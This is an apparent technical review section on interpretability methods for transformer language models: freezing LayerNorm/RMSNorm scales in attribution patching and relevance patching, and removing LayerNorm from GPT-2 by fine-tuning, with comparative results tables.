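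$$x \mapsto \frac{\gamma \odot Cx}{\sigma_0} + \beta$$

Freezing the normalization scale turns each normalization layer into a fixed matrix plus a constant. On the prompt that supplied the scales, the frozen model gives exactly the same output as the original. On another prompt, or after an intervention, the outputs can differ, so each frozen map is valid for only one input. The rest of the model stays nonlinear, because freezing the scale doesn't change the attention softmax or the neurons' activation functions.

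Nanda describes two ways to treat the scale as a constant in code. One blocks the gradient at the denominator, which changes only the backward pass. The other overwrites each newly computed scale with its cached value, which changes what the model computes.

### Forward pass, gradient and ablation

A frozen forward pass splits up an output that the model has already produced. Direct logit attribution does this at the final normalization. ALTI-Logit carries the split further back, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) extended it to Llama models with RMSNorm. The method runs the model once and records the hidden states, then makes a second pass with the scales and attention weights held at their recorded values. Biases aside, the logit is then a sum of one term per MLP block and one per input token. These terms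 show how the logit divides among the parts of the model given the recorded scales, but not what would happen if one of those parts were removed.

A frozen gradient leaves the forward pass unchanged but detaches the denominator in the backward pass, treating it as a constant. The Jacobian from the previous section simplifies to $I/\sigma$, which no longer removes changes along the stream. Each score then estimates how the output would respond to a change in a component if the scale stayed fixed, and one backward pass computes the scores for every component.

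This repairs the earlier example of patching the whole final stream. There the logit difference went from $L = -3$ to $L' = 3$, a change of 6, and the ordinary gradient gave 4.5. The frozen gradient gives

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{u \cdot (r' - r)}{\sigma(r)} = \frac{\sigma(r')}{\sigma(r)}\,L' - L$$

which is exactly 6 when the two streams are equally long. If the new stream is 10% longer, the estimate is 6.3. The angle between the streams has dropped out, and the remaining error comes only from the difference in length.

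Researchers can also freeze the scale during an ablation. They remove a component and let the model recompute everything else, but substitute the stored scales. This measures the damage done through every route except the scale, and the difference between that and the damage from an ordinary ablation is the scale's contribution. The experiments on backup heads and confidence neurons in the previous section used this method. Each ablation requires a separate run, and the result depends on which normalizations are frozen. Freezing the last one blocks only the rescaling of the logits, while freezing all 25 also blocks changes in how sharply later heads attend.

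The same design can hold other values constant. After removing the name movers, *Conditional Co-Ablation* fixes the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference then falls sharply, which confirms that the backup heads account for much of the repair.

The three kinds of freezing give the same result at the final normalization, where only a linear readout follows, but they differ when something nonlinear follows. Take the earlier stream $r = (3, 4)$, made of $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$. Suppose a neuron takes the first coordinate after RMSNorm, subtracts 0.5, and outputs the result if it is positive. Its input is 0.85 and its output is 0.35. A frozen forward pass can divide the 0.85 between $a$ and $b$, with all of it going to $a$, but it cannot divide the 0.35 without a further rule for the neuron.

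| Method | Effect of $a$ on the neuron | Effect of $b$ on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen gradient times contribution | 0.85 | 0 |
| Ablation with the scale frozen | 0.35 | 0 |
| Ordinary ablation | 0.35 | −0.57 |

The frozen gradient attributes more to $a$ than the neuron's entire output, because it extrapolates a slope of 1 past the point where the neuron switches off. Only the ordinary ablation shows an effect from $b$. Removing $b$ in the frozen ablation leaves the vector $(0.85, 0)$, whose root mean square is 0.6. In normal use, RMSNorm always produces vectors with a root mean square of about 1 before the learned weights are applied, so the frozen ablation gives later blocks an input of a size they would never otherwise receive.

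### Relevance collapse

The frozen gradient entered transformer research through work on explaining predictions by their input words. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, started from layer-wise relevance propagation. The simplest candidate for a rule is gradient times input, $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. They checked whether it keeps the total constant as it passes back through each part of a transformer, and for LayerNorm without its learned weights they proved that

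$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j)$$

where $y$ is the normalized vector and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance survives. They call this relevance collapse.

Relevance collapses at LayerNorm for the same reason that the gradient scores summed to zero in the two-vector example. The sum of gradient times input is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input is scaled up, and LayerNorm cancels that scaling. The individual scores can still be large, as 0.54 and −0.54 were, but they no longer add up to the output. In GPT-2-style models, the residual stream bypasses each block, so the collapse affects only the relevance that passes back through the block. The final normalization has no bypass, so the collapse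 there affects all the relevance.

Their remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant. LayerNorm is then linear, and the standard rule for linear layers shares out the relevance in proportion to each input's contribution:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{C_{ji}\,x_i}{\sum_k C_{jk}\,x_k}\,R(y_j)$$

The scale cancels, and summing over $i$ returns the full total. In code, the change requires only one detach call per normalization. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the model's output on a movie-review classifier and a digit classifier. With gradient times input, the sums matched the output poorly, and for digits they were almost anticorrelated with it. Detaching the denominators and the attention weights brought the sums close to the output, with small gaps that probably come from bias terms. The step has since become routine. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts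 attribution rules as a two-player game, for example, uses it for vision transformers without further argument.

### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the rules from input words to internal components. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

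$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = \rho \cdot \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is again the difference between the component's values on the two prompts. RelP computes the coefficient using an ordinary backward pass with several operations altered at once. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass | Models on which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | Hold the scale constant | All |
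| GELU, SiLU | Write the activation as input times a factor, and hold the factor constant | All |
| Linear layer | Ordinary gradient (variants exist that suppress noise or favour positive contributions) | All |
| Multiplicative gate | Halve the gradient | Qwen2, Gemma 2 |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant | None |

The rule for activation functions follows the same principle as freezing the scale. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = -1$ the factor is 0.16, but the slope of the curve is −0.08, so using the gradient to estimate the effect of moving the input to zero gives the wrong sign. Holding the factor constant replaces the tangent at the current point with a straight line from the origin to that point. Freezing the scale does the same for normalization, since $1/\sigma$ is the ratio of output to input. In both cases the rule is less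 accurate for tiny changes but better approximates large ones.

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the Mary task with 100 prompt pairs built from three sentence templates. The second prompt in each pair swaps the subject and the indirect object and keeps all other tokens. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs and measured the effect on the logit difference. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each low-compute estimate and the result of activation patching. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise and fall in exact proportion to the true effects.

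| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching / RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching / RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
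| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The average correlation rises from 0.48 to 0.93 for MLP outputs and from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream. For attention outputs it rises only from 0.82 to 0.91, and much of that increase comes from GPT-2 Large. Ordinary gradients already worked well for attention outputs, which fits the earlier point that a typical head's output is nearly perpendicular to the stream.

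The most striking result, the jump from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, probably overstates how bad attribution patching is for a typical MLP. Pearson correlations are sensitive to extreme values, so a very wrong estimate for one block can pull the figure towards zero. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda's estimates failed at one block, the first MLP, which seems to act as an extension of the token embedding. Jafari and colleagues' plots show RelP improving on attribution patching at the same block.

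RelP's weakest results are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. The correlation of 0.57 means its scores account for about a third of the variation in the true effects. Qwen2-0.5B also has gated MLPs and RMSNorm, yet its correlations are all above 0.92, so these features alone don't explain the drop. Size may matter, but two models on one task are too few to tell.

In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with sparse autoencoder features as the nodes. These circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with integrated gradients, the averaging method that EAP-IG also uses. RelP required only a fraction of the computation, because integrated gradients needed ten steps.

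### How much the normalization rule contributes

For GPT-2 and Pythia, only two of RelP's rules, the frozen scale and the rule for GELU, can account for the improvement. The linear rule is the ordinary gradient, and Jafari and colleagues did not use the gate and attention rules on these models. They always applied the frozen scale and the GELU rule together, so we cannot tell from the correlations how much each contributed.

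Attribution patching was no more accurate in the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* also tested a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that kept LayerNorm, and the errors on the residual stream were again similar. On the same task, RelP improves the residual-stream correlation in the original GPT-2 Small from 0.753 to 0.968 without changing the attention softmax. The GELU rule may therefore account for much of the improvement. This inference is indirect and loose, because fine-tuning also changes the weights and because one experiment measured absolute error and the other correlation.

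Ali and colleagues tested the normalization rule alone, but on input words instead of internal components. For text, they replaced every token with a placeholder and then restored the tokens in order of relevance. If the explanation is good, the probability of the correct class rises quickly, which they measured by the area under the probability curve. Seven of the nine datasets were text, one was molecules, and one was images of digits.

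| Rules applied | Average area under the curve, nine datasets |
|---|---|
| None (gradient times input) | 0.728 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.737 |
| Constant normalization scale | 0.777 |
| Both | 0.783 |

The normalization rule alone produced about nine tenths of the total gain and improved the result on every dataset, while the attention rule alone made the results on two datasets slightly worse. This is the clearest support for freezing the scale, but it comes from small classifiers and from gradient times input, which measures each word against an input of zero. Attribution patching measures the difference between two similar prompts, where the collapse of the total attribution matters less.

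The rule mattered less in a test closer to circuit work. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) modified the backward pass of edge attribution patching. They evaluated the resulting circuits in GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on tasks including the Mary task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Freezing the scale alone brought small and inconsistent gains. Gains were considerably larger when they also halved the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. One plausible reason is that an error at any operation spreads to all the components before it, so correcting a single source can leave the ranking of edges almost as distorted as before.

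The normalization rule clearly helps attribute an output to input words. For circuits, the evidence supports using it together with other rules, but nobody has shown that it accounts for RelP's large gains.

### Effects that act through the scale

The main objection to freezing the scale is that it leaves out part of the model's computation. Contribution $b$ in the two-vector example receives a score of zero although it lowers the logit, and confidence neurons receive scores near zero for the same reason. Frozen scores also omit the self-repair through the scale that Rushing and Nanda measured. In his account of attribution patching, Nanda wrote that treating scales as constant is principled if the model does not use LayerNorm for computation, and a bad choice if it does. He left open whether models use it this way, and later work on confidence neurons shows that some components do.

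Often, though, researchers don't want to measure these effects. The final normalization preserves the order of the logits, so it cannot change whether "Mary" or "John" scores higher. A search for the heads that determine the name should exclude a neuron that only lowers the model's confidence in every name. Edin and colleagues go further and treat the scale's response as a source of error in ordinary gradients. When a component grows, the scale shrinks everything, including that component, so the gradient understates the component's contribution. On this view, the frozen score better measures a component's contribution, while ordinary ablation better measures what the model would lose without it.

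The defence is weaker for normalizations inside the model, where a change of scale can alter attention and neuron activations and so affect which name gets the higher logit. Jafari and colleagues' experiment tests how much this matters, because it uses activation patching as the reference measurement, which lets every scale change. RelP's correlations with activation patching of 0.96 and above in GPT-2 Small would be hard to explain if effects through the scale were large on that task. The result supports freezing the scales when measuring logit differences on similar prompts, but it does not extend to a single logit or to the model's overall confidence, where the scale has more influence.

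Researchers who want to keep the scale's response can correct the gradient instead. Zhang and Wang add the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, which requires one more backward pass for each component they correct. Their reliability score is the size of this term divided by that of the first-order estimate, and they correct only the components with a high score. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that takes five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82%.

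The smaller steps matter for normalization because the second-order term can overshoot. In the example of patching the whole final stream, adding that term moves the estimate from 4.5 to 7.9, when the true effect is 6. Splitting the patch into two steps brings the estimate to 6.6. Freezing the scale gives exactly 6 here, but only because the original and patched streams have the same length. Unlike the frozen estimate, the corrected gradient is guaranteed to converge on the true effect with more steps, whatever the lengths.

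Researchers often use scores computed with the scale frozen to select candidates, then test them in the unmodified model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using a version of RelP that also holds attention patterns constant. They then set all neurons outside the selected group to their average activations and let the normalization scales change in response. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. Integrated gradients with ten backward passes needed more neurons for the same result.

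The list of candidates depends more on the attribution rules in some studies than in others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked neurons in Pythia-1B with both RelP and integrated gradients. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons (a Jaccard index of 0.79), and all 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both. The circuits that Li and Subramani found with RelP and EAP-IG had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. Their version of RelP freezes the attention pattern as well as the scale and halves the gradient at gates, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to normalization specifically. Testing candidates with the scales free to change will expose neurons or heads that scored too high. It will not recover a component that acts mainly through the scale, because scoring with the scale frozen leaves that component off the list.

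## Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Freezing the scale leaves the model unchanged and makes its normalization linear for one prompt at a time. A more drastic approach is to replace each normalization scale with a fixed number that is the same for all inputs, then fine-tune the model until it works again. LayerNorm then folds completely into the neighbouring weights, and only the attention softmax and the neurons' activation functions remain nonlinear. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did this to GPT-2 Small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues) extended the method to all four GPT-2 models, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, and tested several interpretability tools on the resulting models.

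### One normalization at a time

The replacement for a LayerNorm is

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average scale over many tokens. Unlike a scale recorded on the prompt itself, this average is only roughly right for any given token. Heimersheim expected the replacement to work because the scale in GPT-2 varies little from token to token, with two exceptions: the first token of a prompt and the end-of-text token that separates documents. Their vectors in the residual stream are much longer than the rest. In GPT-2 Medium the first token's vector grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, so dividing it by a scale that suits the other tokens would give the next block an input several times too large.

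Replacing all the scales at once destroys the model. The loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, either overflows or stays far above 20. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Heimersheim therefore replaced the scales one after another and let the model recover in between. The LayerNorm before attention counts as two, one for queries and keys and one for values, which makes 37 removals in GPT-2 Small and 145 in GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues kept this order and removed each kind from the first layer to the last before starting on the next:

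| LayerNorm removed | Fine-tuning steps, GPT-2 Small | Fine-tuning steps, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Before each MLP | 20–42 | 50–238 |
| Before queries and keys | 44–66 | 242–430 |
| Before values | 68–101 | 434–716 |
| Before the unembedding | 104 | 722 |
| Final model | 300 | 800 |

Each step uses about half a million tokens of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The whole procedure took 1.5 GPU-hours for GPT-2 Small and 26 for GPT-2 XL.

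Heimersheim found the order of removal by trial and error. In his blog post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, he reported that removing the final LayerNorm last barely raised the loss, while removing it first raised the loss so much that 400 further iterations brought it down only to 3.138. The LayerNorms before values were the hardest to remove. A plausible reason is that attention weights always add up to 1, which limits the damage from queries and keys of the wrong size, whereas a value vector that is too long goes into the residual stream at full length. Many heads also attend mostly to the first token, whose vector an average scale fits worst.

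Heimersheim handled the exceptional tokens by giving them a second fixed scale and removing it towards the end of training. The best model needed about 1,200 steps. Its loss on OpenWebText was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control that received the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing scores 25%, the model scored 29.5% and the control 30.0%. Heimersheim estimated from scaling laws that a loss increase of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

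### Evening out the lengths

According to the blog version of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the 2024 method worked on GPT-2 Small and Medium, but the gradients exploded on Large and XL. Training collapsed over several steps or in a single one, most often during the removal of the LayerNorms before the values. Ending the special treatment of the first token almost always caused a spike from which the model did not recover. Baroni and colleagues suspected that the number they had frozen no longer matched the scale the model was producing.

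They made two changes. Heimersheim had computed the averages in advance from 16 prompts, so they were out of date by the time of a late removal. The new procedure keeps updating each average until the moment of removal, using a running average for the two larger models. It also adds an auxiliary loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(\sigma_t - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the scale of token $t$ at the final normalization and $\hat\sigma$ is the batch average without the first and end-of-text tokens. The penalty pushes unusually long vectors towards the length of the others. It made the loss curves visibly smoother, and the model learned to satisfy it early in training, before most of the removals. Since both changes came in together, the earlier failures on Large and XL do not show that the auxiliary loss is indispensable by itself.

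Even with both changes, some runs failed, and the larger models needed extensive tuning of the learning rate and other settings.

### What the removal costs

Baroni and colleagues measured the loss on OpenWebText, on The Pile (a broader collection that includes code and legal documents), and on a filtered Pile. The filter drops every sequence containing a token that never appears in a large sample of OpenWebText, such as certain control characters. Each cell gives the loss of the original model, the vanilla control and the model without LayerNorm.

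| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 / 3.013 / 3.080 | 2.845 / 2.851 / 2.885 | 2.790 / 2.811 / 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 / 2.739 / 2.764 | 2.516 / 2.575 / 2.658 | 2.539 / 2.572 / 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 / 2.624 / 2.638 | 2.532 / 2.623 / 2.750 | 2.435 / 2.507 / 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 / 2.480 / 2.505 | 2.444 / 2.467 / 130.220 | 2.374 / 2.382 / 2.399 |

The measured effect of removing LayerNorm depends on the baseline. On OpenWebText, the models without LayerNorm have a lower cross-entropy loss than the originals, but only because they had just been fine-tuned on that dataset. On the filtered Pile, their loss is 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the originals'. Part of that increase comes from fine-tuning on OpenWebText, which also raises the loss of the vanilla controls that keep LayerNorm. For GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.073 of the 0.081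 increase. Compared with the controls, removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.07 on these two datasets. At the upper end, the correct token's probability is about 6% lower on average.

Longer training did not close the gap to the vanilla controls. Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit. A later result casts some doubt on this. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the LayerNorms together instead of switching them off in turn. Each one becomes a mixture,

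$$\beta + g\,\gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + (1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma \odot (x - \mu(x))$$

and a single gate $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. The constant $c$ makes the two branches match as closely as possible when the fade begins, and $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of $\gamma$. Their GPT-2 Large without any LayerNorm reached 2.623 on OpenWebText and 2.481 on the filtered Pile, slightly better than the vanilla control on both. The other three sizes still trail their controls, so the gap seems to depend on the recipe as well as on the missing LayerNorm.

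GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a loss of 130 on The Pile, and three sequences out of 10,000 cause the whole excess. The model is normal on almost all text, with a median loss per token of 1.09, against 1.01 for the original. In each of the three sequences, the failure begins just after a line break, when a form feed, a tab or a second line break forms a combination that the fine-tuning data did not contain. The loss on the following tokens climbs into the hundreds of thousands, and in places into the millions.

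A final LayerNorm prevents such losses because dividing by the scale gives every vector the same length before the learned weights apply, which limits how large the logits can be. With a fixed divisor, a vector that is a thousand times too long produces logits a thousand times too large. Later tokens can also attend to the damaged position and copy from it, which may be why the error spreads through the rest of the sequence. Removing normalization does not make this failure inevitable, since Kanavalau and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL scores 2.65 on The Pile without any LayerNorm. Interpretability researchers can detect the failure by checking a model's loss on the prompts they study, especially code and text with unusual formatting.

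### Exact attribution and unchanged patching errors

With no scale left to change, direct logit attribution becomes exact. In the formula that links attribution to the direct effect, the factor $g$ by which removing a component enlarges the others is always 1, which leaves

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{DLA}(c)$$

Baroni and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they computed both quantities for the logit of the correct next token, then divided the average absolute difference between them by the average size of the direct effect.

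| GPT-2 Small | Attribution error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Vanilla control | 58% | 39–75% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero error follows from the algebra, so it is more a check on the implementation than a finding about language models. The 49% error is more informative because it measures how inaccurate frozen-scale attribution can be in an ordinary GPT-2. However, it applies to single logits, where the scale matters most, and the error would probably have been smaller for the difference between two logits, as in the Mary task. Attribution in the model without LayerNorm is also exact only for direct effects, since later heads can still compensate when an earlier one is removed.

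Because Nanda had singled out LayerNorm as an especially troublesome nonlinearity for attribution patching, Baroni and colleagues expected better estimates without it. They tested this on GPT-2 Small by patching the residual stream before each block, using 480 prompts of the Mary type with varied names, places and objects. At each layer, they summed the absolute errors across token positions for each model, then subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the vanilla control, so a positive difference would mean that removal had helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were no better and perhaps marginally worse.

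### The conflict with relevance patching

Removing the scale altogether does not help here, which seems to contradict the success of RelP, where holding the scale constant in the backward pass does help.

The simplest explanation is that RelP also has a rule for GELU. Removing LayerNorm doesn't change the gradients of GELU or the attention softmax, and an accurate rule for normalization may help only when the neurons also have an accurate rule.

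RelP changes only the estimate of a patch's effect, whereas removing LayerNorm changes the model and therefore the true effect as well. In the original model, each block receives a vector of standard length, however much a patch lengthens the residual stream. Without LayerNorm, the extra length passes straight into the queries, keys and neuron inputs, so removal may replace LayerNorm's curvature with curvature from the nonlinear responses of softmax and GELU.

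The conflict may be partly due to different measurements. Jafari and colleagues reported correlations, while Baroni and colleagues added up absolute errors, and a method can have a high correlation but large absolute errors. Suppose the true effects at three positions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a method estimates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the estimates miss half of the total effect.

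The choice of patching sites also matters. Baroni and colleagues patched the stream before each block, so at least one attention layer and one MLP always followed. They did not patch after the last block, where only the final normalization and the unembedding remain. This is the one site where removing LayerNorm is certain to help, because the ordinary gradient is inaccurate there in a model with LayerNorm but must be exact in a model without it.

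LayerNorm still does not appear to be the main obstacle to attribution patching. At the sites Baroni and colleagues tested, other nonlinearities produce enough error to hide any error from LayerNorm. RelP's results are compatible with this if most of its improvement comes from its GELU rule, or if its two rules work only in combination. Applying each rule separately to GPT-2 Small, with and without LayerNorm, would distinguish these explanations.

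### First tokens and attention sinks

Many attention heads in language models attend heavily to the first token when there is nothing useful to copy, a pattern called an attention sink. Researchers have linked sinks to the first token's unusually long vector. In GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, the length of that vector stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, like the lengths of other tokens' vectors.

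The fixed divisor explains the change better than the auxiliary loss does. LayerNorm lets a vector grow sevenfold in the stream and still reach the next block at normal size. When the divisor is fixed, the next block receives the full sevenfold input, which creates pressure during training to keep vectors short. The auxiliary loss is not the main cause, because the same change appeared in runs without it. The loss also acts only at the final normalization, and in ordinary GPT-2 models the first token's vector has already shrunk again by then.

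Attention sinks mostly remain after LayerNorm is removed. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% in the original GPT-2 Medium to 45% without LayerNorm. That is a modest drop given how much the length of the first token's vector changed. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports a similar result for a different normalization design, in which adding an RMSNorm to each block's output suppressed the extreme activations but left the rate of attention sinks almost unchanged. A long first-token vector is evidently only one of the ways a model can form a sink.

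### Confidence neurons and calibration

Confidence neurons act by increasing the norm of the residual stream, which makes the final normalization shrink the logits. Baroni and colleagues searched each version of GPT-2 Medium for neurons with large output weights and a nearly uniform effect on the logits. The same three neurons ranked highest in every version, so fine-tuning had preserved their weights, but it had not preserved their function. Setting all three to their average activations lowered the entropy of the original model's predictions by over 3% and changed its loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, doing so changed neither entropy nor loss.

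Confidence neurons also weakened in the fine-tuned vanilla control, so part of the difference from the original GPT-2 comes from fine-tuning itself. The blog version of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* offers no good explanation for this weakening. The effect also fades with model size, and in GPT-2 XL, ablating the original model's top three neurons shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the shift in smaller models.

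A model without working confidence neurons might be expected to overstate its certainty, and GPT-2 Medium does after LayerNorm is removed. The average entropy of its predictions falls from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, rises to 0.034. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* gives the original model's error as 0.0019, with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The value is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, so the error roughly doubles.

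In GPT-2 XL the effect is slight:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Vanilla control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Calibration is a little worse than in either baseline. But entropy is higher than in the vanilla control, so removing LayerNorm did not make this model more confident than fine-tuning alone did. Baroni and colleagues describe all their models without LayerNorm as significantly overconfident, but that description fits GPT-2 Medium much better than XL.

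Dead confidence neurons explain only part of the change. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three confidence neurons in vanilla GPT-2 Small, its entropy dropped to about 2.785, matching the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06.

Another possible cause lies in the training itself. Kanavalau and colleagues showed that a final normalization prevents a model from lowering its loss just by lengthening the stream. Without it, let $z$ be the logits, $p$ the probability of the correct token $y$, and $m > 0$ its lead over the runner-up. The loss $\ell$ then changes with the length of the final stream $h$ at the rate

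$$\nabla_h \ell \cdot h = \mathbb{E}_p[z] - z_y \le -(1-p)\,m$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ is the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the model gives the correct token 80% and a single rival 20%, the lead is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and making the stream 1% longer lowers the loss by about 0.003. Gradient descent will therefore lengthen the stream whenever the model is right. On tokens it gets wrong the pressure usually goes the other way, so the argument does not settle where the balance lies. In their small models trained without a final normalization, the logits did grow rapidly.

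The auxiliary loss that Baroni and colleagues used may not stop this growth, because its target is the current batch's average, which can also rise. Kanavalau and colleagues fix the target at the start of the fade, which suppressed most of the growth. They did not measure calibration, so it is unknown whether this change would also correct the overconfidence.

### How good a stand-in for GPT-2?

Researchers could use a model without LayerNorm as a simpler example of a language model or as a substitute for the original GPT-2. Heimersheim mainly had the first use in mind. On this view, differences from GPT-2 matter little, because nobody studies GPT-2 for its own sake and fully explaining any competent language model would be progress. The small increase in loss is good evidence that the model suits this use.

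Using the model without LayerNorm as a substitute for the original requires more care. It is encouraging that fine-tuning was short, that the confidence neurons kept their weights, and that attribution patching on the Mary prompts gave very similar results in all three versions of GPT-2 Small. But that comparison covers the residual stream at each layer and position, so it doesn't show whether the same heads produce the results. Heimersheim expected similar but not identical mechanisms and was unsure whether findings would carry over. Baroni and colleagues also advise caution and left circuit discovery on these models to later work.

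Fine-tuning shows that a model can learn to work without LayerNorm, but not whether the original model uses it. Heimersheim therefore goes too far in concluding, from how well the fine-tuned model works, that freezing the scale in the original probably hides nothing important. The confidence neurons are a counterexample, since they work through the scale in the original and do nothing once it is fixed. Heimersheim also points out that the original stops working if one swaps in the average scales without retraining. Freezing the recorded scales is a milder intervention than removing LayerNorm or using average scales, and RelP's close match with activation patching in GPT-2 Small is better evidence for it than the fine-tuning result.

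To support a claim about GPT-2 itself, researchers should find a mechanism in the simpler model and confirm it in the original by intervention. They should also include the vanilla control in the comparison, because without it they could mistake an effect of fine-tuning, such as the weakening of the confidence neurons, for an effect of removing LayerNorm.

### Newer models and RMSNorm

The claims about this work have become more modest. The July 2025 abstract concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, the workshop version of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* called LayerNorm "not essential at inference". For ICLR 2026, Baroni, Khara and colleagues renamed the paper *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and limited the conclusion to "these models". Their conference slides list as open questions whether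 removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, what makes training unstable, and why the resulting models are overconfident.

RMSNorm should pose no new problem in principle, since it involves the same division. Kanavalau and colleagues trained models with RMSNorm, SwiGLU neurons and 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories, and gradually removed the normalization during training. Removing every normalization raised the loss by 0.8 to 1.8% compared with ordinary training. Keeping only the final normalization was more stable and raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%. This stops components from influencing later blocks through the normalization scale, but it doesn't allow exact logit attribution.

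These models are several hundred times smaller than a typical open model, and Kanavalau and colleagues note that their experiments do not cover the extreme activations found in large models. No one appears to have published a version of Llama, Qwen or Gemma with normalization removed. Llama is the closest to what researchers have already tried, because it normalizes only at the entrance to each block and before the unembedding. Qwen3 would also require removing the scales of queries and keys, and Gemma 3 would require removing both those and the scales of the block outputs.

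### Dynamic Tanh

Another way to avoid the normalization scale is to design a model without one. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalization with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes every coordinate of the stream separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number. Transformers with this layer matched or exceeded the performance of normalized ones, but the layer cannot always replace normalization without other changes to training. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that models with Dynamic Tanh quickly diverged at the learning rate that suited the baseline.

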